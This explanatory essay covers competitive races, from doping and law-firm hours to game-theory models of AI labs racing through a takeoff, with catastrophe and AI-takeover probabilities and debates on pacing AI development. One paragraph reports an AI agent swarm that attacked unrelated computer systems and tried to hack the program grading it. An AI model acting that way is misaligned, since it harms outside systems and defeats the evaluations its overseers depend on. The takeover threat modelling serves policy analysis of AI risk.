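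The organisers had predicted several world records, but only one competitor beat a record time. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record. He was also wearing a type of swimsuit that the Olympics had long banned. Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026) counted 13 personal bests, but three winners said they had taken no performance-enhancing drugs. One of them, Fred Kerley, won the men's 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, 0.21 seconds slower than his personal best.

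These results contradict the doping game's assumption that a doped athlete always beats a clean one. If a drug raised an athlete's chance of beating an equal only from 50% to 60%, it would add 10 points, not 50, to the expected winnings in the example. Testers could then deter doping by catching one doper in twenty. Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026) concludes that the event did not show a dramatic leap in performance.

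But it was a poor test of the drugs themselves. The clean winners may have been better athletes, and nobody knows how fast the doped ones would have been without drugs. A small effect can also decide a race between equals, and Gkolomeev beat the record by only about a third of 1%.

The competitors chose to enter an event that permitted doping, so the high rate of doping doesn't show that they felt pushed into it either. The money may have attracted them more than the drugs did. Hunter Armstrong, who won the men's 50 metres backstroke and said he was clean, reported that eight members of the US national swimming team had asked him how to enter the next Games (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid*). If clean athletes can win there, a swimmer could want to enter without wanting to dope.

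### Long hours as a signal

Lawyers face a similar problem with effort. *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) studied large American law firms, where partners share the firm's income and so want new partners who will work very hard. The firm cannot directly see how willing an associate (a junior lawyer) is to do this, so it uses the hours associates bill to clients as an indicator when deciding whom to promote. Associates who want promotion therefore have a reason to work longer than they would otherwise choose. Data from two large firms supported the conclusion that associates worked inefficiently long hours.

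Suppose one associate would like to bill 2,000 hours a year and another 1,800. The second bills 2,000 to look as keen as the first, so the first bills 2,200 to stand out. If both cut their hours by a tenth, the firm could still tell which was keener. Under a flat limit of 1,900 hours, both would probably bill exactly 1,900. The firm would then need another sign of keenness, and associates might compete by answering messages at midnight, for example. A shared rule works badly if competitors can switch to something it does not cover, as cyclists did when they turned to doses too small for the biological passport to detect.

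### Choosing embryos

Parents who select embryos change their successors instead of themselves. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 6,823 Americans about three ways to improve a child's chance of attending one of the country's top 100 colleges: screening embryos using many genetic variants at once, editing an embryo's genes, and a course for the SAT, a college admissions test. They randomly assigned each person one method and asked how likely that person would be to use it. They told everyone to assume that the method was free and would raise the child's chance from 3% to 5%. They also told people asked about a genetic method to assume that it was safe and that they were already having IVF.

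The researchers also told some respondents that one in ten people in their position used the service, and others that nine in ten did.

| Service | Average stated likelihood of using it | Share more than 50% likely to use it | Increase in average when nine in ten used it instead of one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | 34% | 28% | 4 points |
| Embryo screening | 43% | 38% | 5 points |
| SAT course | 69% | 68% | 4 points |

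People were more willing to use each service if they thought it was common, but the effect was small. For embryo screening, an 80-percentage-point increase in other people's use raised willingness by 5 points. An effect that small would not by itself make a rare practice universal.

The experiment may understate competitive pressure because both groups heard that the service would raise a child's chance from 3% to 5%, which cannot be true for everyone. If all families used the service and the top colleges admitted no more students, the average chance would still be 3%, and a child whose parents had refused would probably fall below it. Respondents who believed the figures had no reason to fear this, so the increase may reflect reassurance that the practice was normal. The survey also did not ask whether people would prefer a rule against selecting embryos for this purpose. Meyer and colleagues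 point out that someone might want less inequality in society and still choose a technology that increases it.

Attitudes can also change quickly, which a single survey cannot show. In a 1969 poll, most Americans objected to IVF. A month after the first IVF baby was born in 1978, more than 60% supported it and said they would consider using it.

Meyer and colleagues warn that the gains from embryo screening could build up over several generations of a family. Of the practices described here, this is the closest to compounding self-improvement, but each round takes decades, and choosing an embryo does not speed up the next choice. Similarly, a dose of EPO does not help a rider develop a better drug, and a late night at the office does not make the next one more productive. If each change let an agent make the next one 10% faster, it would be working at about 2.6 times its original speed after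 ten changes. An early lead would then tend to grow, so it would be worth far more than a lead in a bicycle race, and rivals would have a stronger reason to hurry.

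## How much faster does competition make AI developers go?

The available figures for how much competition speeds up AI developers come from mathematical models, because nobody has seen developers work under a common speed limit. A 2013 model treats the race as a choice between winning and being careful. A more detailed 2026 model includes dates and probabilities, and in its main scenario three competing labs move almost four times as fast as they would if they chose their speed jointly.

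### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and m. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team.

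A working AI is worth 1 point to the team that built it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. The enmity e is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε changes its prospects in two ways:

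- Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Each extra win gives it s points instead of the s(1 − e) it would get from a rival's win, so it gains εse/m overall.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work, so it loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss. This happens at a safety level of s = m/(ne), capped at 1, which matches the paper's solution. If m and e are both 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when two are competing and 0.2 when five are, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

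All the teams would vote for a rule requiring complete safety. When the teams are equally cautious, each still has a 1/n chance of winning, so with e = 1 the rule would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5 in a race of two, and from 0.04 to 0.2 in a race of five.

Teams need the rule less when they are less hostile. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety without any rule, and five teams choose a safety level of 0.4. A larger m also helps, because it makes skill matter more than risk-taking. With m = 2, even two bitterly hostile teams choose complete safety.

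### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams with e = 1:

| What each team knows | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. With these numbers, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a very weak team takes almost no precautions. The stronger team still wins, so the outcome is most dangerous when both teams are weak. A team that does not know whether it is weak has less reason to take risks.

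If the teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.3. Its rival can win by choosing a level just under 0.2, which gives it an almost 20% chance of success. The rival prefers this to letting the leader win, because it then gains nothing. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety to 0.1, because the rival would then have to give up all safety to overtake it. When m = 1, the average lead is a third, so the winner's safety level also averages a third.

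This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the team with the lower score some chance of winning too. It finds that knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if a small lead nearly decides the race. If luck matters more, knowing everyone's capability is safer, because teams in a close race gain less from cutting corners, and teams that are far apart still compete less. In one example, the switch happens when a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Knowing nobody's capability is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

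The Cold War illustrates both effects. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw that it had a close rival in space and hurried to launch its own satellite, which it did four months later. In the missile race, by contrast, the Soviet Union boasted about its arsenal but kept the real numbers secret. The US Air Force thought it was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles, compared with its own 40. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

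In the 2013 model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser runs dangerous tests. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, bitter enemies who do not know their capabilities choose half as much safety as before, unless they already had more safety than they needed. They choose less because each team's own caution now removes only half as much of the danger it would face after winning.

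### When one agent's speed endangers all

The worked example with two agents left out shared hazard, the risk of disaster that each agent's speed creates for everyone. Suppose now that each change either agent makes costs both agents h points in extra risk. The first agent's payoff becomes

a(r₁ − r₂) − (c/2)(r₁ − r∗)² − h(r₁ + r₂)

where r∗ is now the speed that would suit an agent if there were no hazard. As before, let r∗ = 2, a = 3 and c = 1, and let h = 0.5.

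An agent that speeds up alone still gains 3 points per change from the lead, but now loses half a point to the hazard. Both agents therefore race at r∗ + (a − h)/c, which is 4.5 changes a year instead of 5. Under a common rule, both agents speed up or slow down together, so each loses a full point to the hazard for every extra change a year. The rate they would choose together falls further, to r∗ − 2h/c, which is 1 instead of 2. The hazard slows the race a little, but it widens the gap between the racing rate and the preferred rate from 3 to 3.5 and raises each agent's loss from racing from 4.5 to about 6.1.

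Agents can go too fast even if being ahead is worth nothing (a = 0). In that case, each makes 1.5 changes a year, though both would prefer that each make 1. Each change makes the other agent lose half a point, which the agent making the change doesn't take into account.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the danger doesn't slow the race at all. Every player's payoff includes the same risk, so the risk cancels out when a player decides when to deploy, and making the catastrophe worse deters nobody. In the worked example, by contrast, agents that slow down alone make themselves somewhat safer.

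### Gan's three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that face a prize for speed and a shared hazard during a takeoff, a period in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research. The takeoff starts when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Compute doubles every six months. Safety research always gets 5%. The lab chooses a fixed share, x, for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. In the main scenario, racing labs choose x = 50%.

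Research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Better models also speed it up, so the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start. Labs that use 50% of their compute for research finish the takeoff in 18 months, and the second half of the gain in capability takes only the last three months.

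Cutting research delays the finish less than one might expect, because compute keeps growing in the meantime. With x in percent, Gan's equation for the length of the takeoff works out at about

T = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83√(50/x)) months

Halving research from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22.

Meanwhile, labs learn how to make AI safer. Safety knowledge, S, grows by about 0.086 a month however fast capability grows, and it multiplies the danger by e^(−S). A year of learning cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. The hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which a catastrophe such as losing control of an AI occurs, is

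λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] e^(−S)

where F is capability, and h now depends on how capable the AI is. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which adds up with every month that passes. The other term is the danger of moving up to a stronger model that nobody has studied yet, which adds up with every gain in capability. The total hazard over the takeoff is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When labs race, H is about 1.39 and the probability is 75%. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months.

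A lab that goes slower therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends longer at each dangerous level. If all three labs are racing and all delay by a month, the extra knowledge lowers H by about 0.11 and the extra time at dangerous levels raises it by about 0.03, for a net reduction of 0.083.

The labs also compete for a prize worth as much as everything else the three companies are worth combined. Arriving a year earlier than a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of both others has a 55% chance of winning instead of one in three. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

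### One more month

When H falls by 0.01, each lab's expected payoff rises by about 1%. If all three racing labs delayed by another month, each would have the same chance of winning the prize and would gain about 8.3% from the lower risk. Each would lose only 0.25% from arriving later, since the model discounts the future at 3% a year.

A lab that delays alone slows only one of the three sources of danger, so it gains only a third as much as it would from a joint delay, about 2.75%. It loses the same 0.25% from arriving later, plus about 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. The gain and loss are equal, so the lab doesn't delay, even though a joint delay would help all three labs.

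In general, racing labs stop slowing down when the benefit of a joint month's delay falls to

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. For the three labs this is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule they would stop only at r, or 0.25%, which is 33 times lower.

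The table shows where the labs end up. Gan gives the research shares and probabilities, and the 37 months comes from the formula for the length of the takeoff.

| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the harm its speed does to the others | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
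| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in the model maximizes the labs' total payoff, so 69 months reflects the pace they prefer. With no discounting and no risk of catastrophe, each lab would get its full share of the value at stake. By Gan's payoff formula, a lab can expect about 24% of that share when racing and about 79% under the common rule.

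Limiting the delay to 12 months would lower the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, compared with 69 under the unrestricted rule.

### The prize or the hazard?

The share of the extra danger that comes from the prize for speed depends on which of the two causes one removes first. If arriving early stops helping a lab win, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. If each lab first starts counting all the harm its speed does to the others, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the prize then lowers it by another 27 points, or 39% of the gap. The average over both orders is 65%.

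The order matters because the causes multiply each other. In a race of three, a lab that slows down alone makes only a third of the safety gain, so every reason to hurry, including the prize and impatience, counts three times as much as it would under a common rule. A policy that removed either cause would prevent a large part of the danger, but the two reductions can't be added together, since 63 points and 42 points exceed the whole gap.

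Like the better checking tools discussed earlier, more safety research helps less than one might hope, and for a similar reason. Suppose every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. Racing labs would put the other 75% into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, it would be 4.1%.

More productive safety research has a similar effect. If safety knowledge grew 25% faster and labs kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But racing labs would raise their research share to 61%, which would bring the probability back up to 66%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety audits, would leave the race as fast as before because it does not limit speed.

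### More labs

In Gan's model, two labs each put 11% of their compute into research and finish in about 28 months, with a 53% probability of catastrophe. Three labs each choose 50%. Four or five each choose 95%, the most the model allows, and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% probability of catastrophe. An extra competitor gives each lab another rival to win the prize from. It also reduces each lab's share of the total danger, so a lab gains less by slowing down alone.

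These figures assume that, at a given speed, adding a lab does not make the industry more dangerous. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as their number grows. Even so, total risk rises with each added lab in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

In this model, each new lab brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms split the pool, more of it goes to speed, so advanced AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

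Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if they reach their goal. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," as Dziuda explains (UChicago Harris, 2026). This could explain why company leaders warn about the technology while investing heavily in it, though they may also have other reasons, such as believing that their own company would be more careful than its rivals.

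Giving each firm more resources always makes powerful AI arrive sooner. With only a few firms, it can also lower the risk, because each can put more into both speed and safety, so cutting firms' resources would not always make them safer. Limiting the number of competitors can therefore have quite different effects from limiting each one's compute.

### Publishing everything

Gan finds that open publication would slow the race as much as a common rule does. In the ideal version, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all the labs advance together and the prize gives them no reason to hurry. Each lab's research also brings forward everyone's arrival and raises everyone's risk in the same proportion, so each lab weighs the whole danger against the whole gain in time. The labs' average research share falls to 0.06%.

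This doesn't contradict the finding that information can make a race more dangerous, because the teams in the 2013 model learn how capable their rivals are without becoming more capable themselves. A lab that published only its test scores would show its rivals how close they were, while publishing its methods would let them catch up.

In practice, publication would fall short of the ideal. A lab that published late would keep a head start for as long as it waited, and labs could keep some research private. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published.

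### One lab slows down

Suppose one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, as it would under the common rule, while its two rivals remain free to choose their own levels. The rivals slow down too, but only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve, according to Gan.

The restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and by the model's formula its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in a hundred. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though the world is safer. A lab that wanted only to maximise its own payoff would therefore not choose restraint. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles, because it faces less danger and has one fewer serious competitor.

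Milder restraint by the lab alone achieves a similar fraction of the risk reduction that the same restraint by all three labs would. The probability of catastrophe falls to 68% if the lab cuts its research to 10%, and to 52% if all three labs do.

The models differ in how they predict rivals will respond when one company slows down. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors slow down if a firm credibly commits to going more slowly, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's main scenario, rivals hardly respond to a slight slowdown but slow down somewhat after a large one. If the prize were smaller compared with the labs' other value, they would speed up in response to a slight slowdown. Whether rivals also slow down therefore depends on what winning is worth, as well as on whether they believe the company's promise.

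### How far to trust the figures

The 18-month figure for the race rests on Gan's assumption that racing labs would devote half their compute to capability research. Gan then calculated how much a head start must improve their odds to make that worthwhile. If a head start mattered half as much, the labs would use 8% of their compute this way and take about 29 months, with a 49% probability of catastrophe. If it mattered twice as much, they would use 95%. Evidence about how much customers and investors reward the first company to arrive would help to choose between these cases.

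Several other inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by AI Futures Project for regulating AI. It supposes that there are three companies, that a full-speed takeoff lasts a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a regime limiting each company's risk would reduce that chance to about 40%. AI Futures Project offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is.

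A lower risk makes the race less excessive. Gan recalculated the model for a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The labs would then choose a common research share of 0.72%, which by the takeoff formula means about 48 months instead of 69. This common rule would lower the probability by 21 points, to 3.8%. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize would account for 44% of this gap and the shared hazard for more than half.

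If the probability at full speed is below about 11.8%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race, because impatience and the shared hazard would push labs beyond a 50% research share even without a prize for speed. This limit is awkward because Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. A takeoff at full speed should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind, but how much more is uncertain.

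The calculation also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of a head start then makes labs settle on 50%. The same total danger would fall in fewer months, so labs would have more reason to get through it quickly. If a head start is worth as much as in the main scenario, they race at 95%.

These results depend on whether extra time makes AI safer. If safety knowledge did not grow, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. The 69-month path also requires compute to keep doubling every six months, so that it grows about 2,900-fold over that time. A lab that spends 0.06% of its compute on research can finish in less than six years only because its compute grows so much.

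The labs in the model also cannot change their research share as the race unfolds. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can respond to each other, and a high enough risk rules out endless racing. Even Gan's common rule gives the best speed only for the labs. It leaves out the deaths and losses that a catastrophe would cause outside the labs, which would favour a slower pace, and the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner, which would favour a faster one. The labs' preference for a slower pace is inferred from assumed payoffs, not from anything AI companies have said or done.

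## Do AI developers really want to go slower?

To apply the common-rule test to real AI companies, we need to know the speed they choose while their rivals are unrestricted and the speed they would accept if a rule bound them all. The first is easier to measure.

### AI that speeds up its own development

*When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) describes how much of Anthropic's work its AI, Claude, was doing. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours instead of the usual two or three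 days. People still decided which problems mattered and which results to trust.

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress, because someone has to review the code, and experiments still take time to run. To assess progress more directly, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

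Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased internal models puts the estimate at about 1.9. It also makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once and then went on as before, which one can still argue from the public models alone.

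Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That precaution is equally reasonable for a company worried about the pace of the whole field and for one protecting its lead.

Doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose better software and more computing power each supplied half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Suppose also that software progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, growing with the square root of each. Researchers then have to do nine times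 as much work. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, estimates perhaps ten times as much, because the easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times. A speed-up of this kind compounds, so it also makes an early lead more valuable.

Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It is met when capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest rate ever sustained without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors in late 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible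 that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What developers say they want

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signers on the first day, and the number later reached 1,171. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

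The signers described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that going slower would give people time to make AI go well, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that companies might need a way to coordinate. Such common knowledge would help most if the race is a stag hunt, where each company would hold back if it were confident that the others would.

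The letter is weaker evidence than the hockey players' secret ballots. The players voted for a rule, while the signers asked for the means to impose one if it became necessary, which someone can want without wanting to slow down now. The signatures were also public, so colleagues could see who had signed and who hadn't.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, with some sacrificing themselves for the group, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. The swarm did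 little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable one with similar motives could take over the entire internet.

He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Present models are far more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. He also wrote that a coordinated strategy would give companies this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." In his account, the obstacle to slowing down is that rivals could use the time to get ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed the call.

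### What Anthropic has done

Actions that set a developer back are better evidence of what it wants than essays. Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted time to secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment work. No security incident had forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

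But a short delay is a smaller sacrifice than it looks. At the racing rate, the benefit of going slightly faster only just offsets the harm, so an agent loses almost nothing by going slightly slower. In the worked example, an agent that slows from 5 to 4.5 while its rival stays at 5 loses only 0.125 points, compared with 4.5 points for slowing all the way to 2. A company that was happy with the race could accept the same delay. Anthropic also had a selfish reason for part of its delay, since stolen weights would help its rivals.

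The difference between how long Anthropic waits on its own and how long it would like everyone to wait is better evidence. As an experiment, Anthropic waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones. For a law that would bind all the leading companies, Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. A developer that wanted to go slower than competition allows would behave this way. However, the proposal requires nothing of Anthropic until a legislature adopts it, so the longer figure is weaker evidence than the shorter one.

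### Other explanations

Some critics don't believe Anthropic wants to slow down at all. In June the company said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who said the call was not genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead." A warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control also advertises its power, and the article reports that sceptics see such warnings as business strategy. It adds that the announcement came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

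The later delay counts somewhat against this view, since a company interested only in publicity could have published the essay and kept its schedule. The list of signers also counts somewhat against it, because investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic does not explain why senior scientists at OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the same letter, though they may have had other motives.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a different accusation, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to protect itself from competition. A company could do this and still sincerely want to go slower. The leading company may like a speed limit because it would keep rivals behind and let the leader spend less on staying ahead. That company would pass the common-rule test, but one in fourth place might not. Schelling's warning about racketeers applies here, because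 agreement among competitors on a slower pace does not show that the pace is good for anyone else.

Some of the plan's details do not fit the accusation well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes any broad federal bar on stricter state laws and insists that obeying AI legislation should not shield companies from lawsuits. Both positions expose Anthropic to costs that a company writing rules to benefit itself would try to avoid, though a rich company can bear them more easily than a small one.

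The leaders may also want to go only slightly slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He hopes to gain a year or two, well short of the about four extra years that Gan's labs would choose under a common rule.

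His first reason also means that the preferred rate depends on who has to follow the rule. An executive who fears a Chinese lead might vote for a limit that covered Chinese companies but against one that covered only American companies. Amodei's plan reflects this by including the goal of common limits among companies in democratic countries and, as far as possible, agreement with authoritarian governments.

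At least some leading developers would probably accept a slower pace than their current one. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, which has specified a wait that developers would observe together and has adopted a shorter one on its own. For the other companies, the evidence is mainly statements, and nobody has made them specify a pace.

### Should one company stop alone?

A company that thinks the race is too fast could leave it. In late 2026 Scott Alexander, who also devised the story of Gandhi and the pills, named this option SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") in order to argue against it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take the danger seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who share the concern must quit, even if they work on safety,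 and countries that share it must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if others race on.

Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. The world would then have to rely on Plan C, in which the companies that care most about alignment build as large a lead as they can, then pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous. They use the lead to make one system safe and release it just before the less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies have already stopped, they have no lead to use. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest argument is that a global pause probably won't happen, so much of the hope of survival lies in Plan C. But he doubts that stopping would ruin Plan C. He writes that extreme forms of SURA could harm it, but he tentatively expects reasonable ones to help it on balance.

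Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that monitoring and delay cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. Decker expects that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues' model has a similar result when teams know each other's capabilities, in that the closer the race is, the fewer precautions the winner can take. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes stopping now look like a large sacrifice for little gain.

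The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Plan C fails if everyone follows it. Each competitor tends to think of itself as the good one, and if they all speed up to have time for caution later, the result is the race they all fear. Buterin sees little practical difference between Plan C and an openly nationalist plan to dominate AI, since in both, the good side builds the dangerous thing first.

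Alexander replied that he had repeatedly said his first choice was a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. In the passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he accepted that those companies might fail to agree. His reply narrows the disagreement to what a company should do when bargaining has failed. Buterin's difficulty remains, because companies that are all building up a lead have to judge whether the others are really bargaining.

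Mowshowitz thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He thinks resignations do raise the alarm, and that even the careful companies' work leaves less time for safety research. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that Anthropic can do more to improve the industry's practices if it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field. He adds that a company can still set an example from behind, which weakens the case for leading.

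In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that someone on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. He finds the 14-day wait absurdly small. If there are six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point of no return, the waits add up to 84 days. In an earlier post, he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he thought slowing to 85 km/h was a more accurate comparison.

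Häggström's principle is moral, so no forecast would refute it. The rest of the dispute depends largely on the factual question of how much safer the outcome would be if a careful company won the race instead of a careless one. Suppose a global pause gives a 90% chance of a good outcome, and a win by a careless company gives a 20% chance. Suppose also that if the careful company stays in the race, there is a 10% chance of a pause, and without a pause the company has a 50% chance of winning.

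| Chance of a good outcome if the careful company wins | Overall chance if it stays in | Chance of a pause needed to make stopping equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 36% |
| 30% | 31.5% | 16% |

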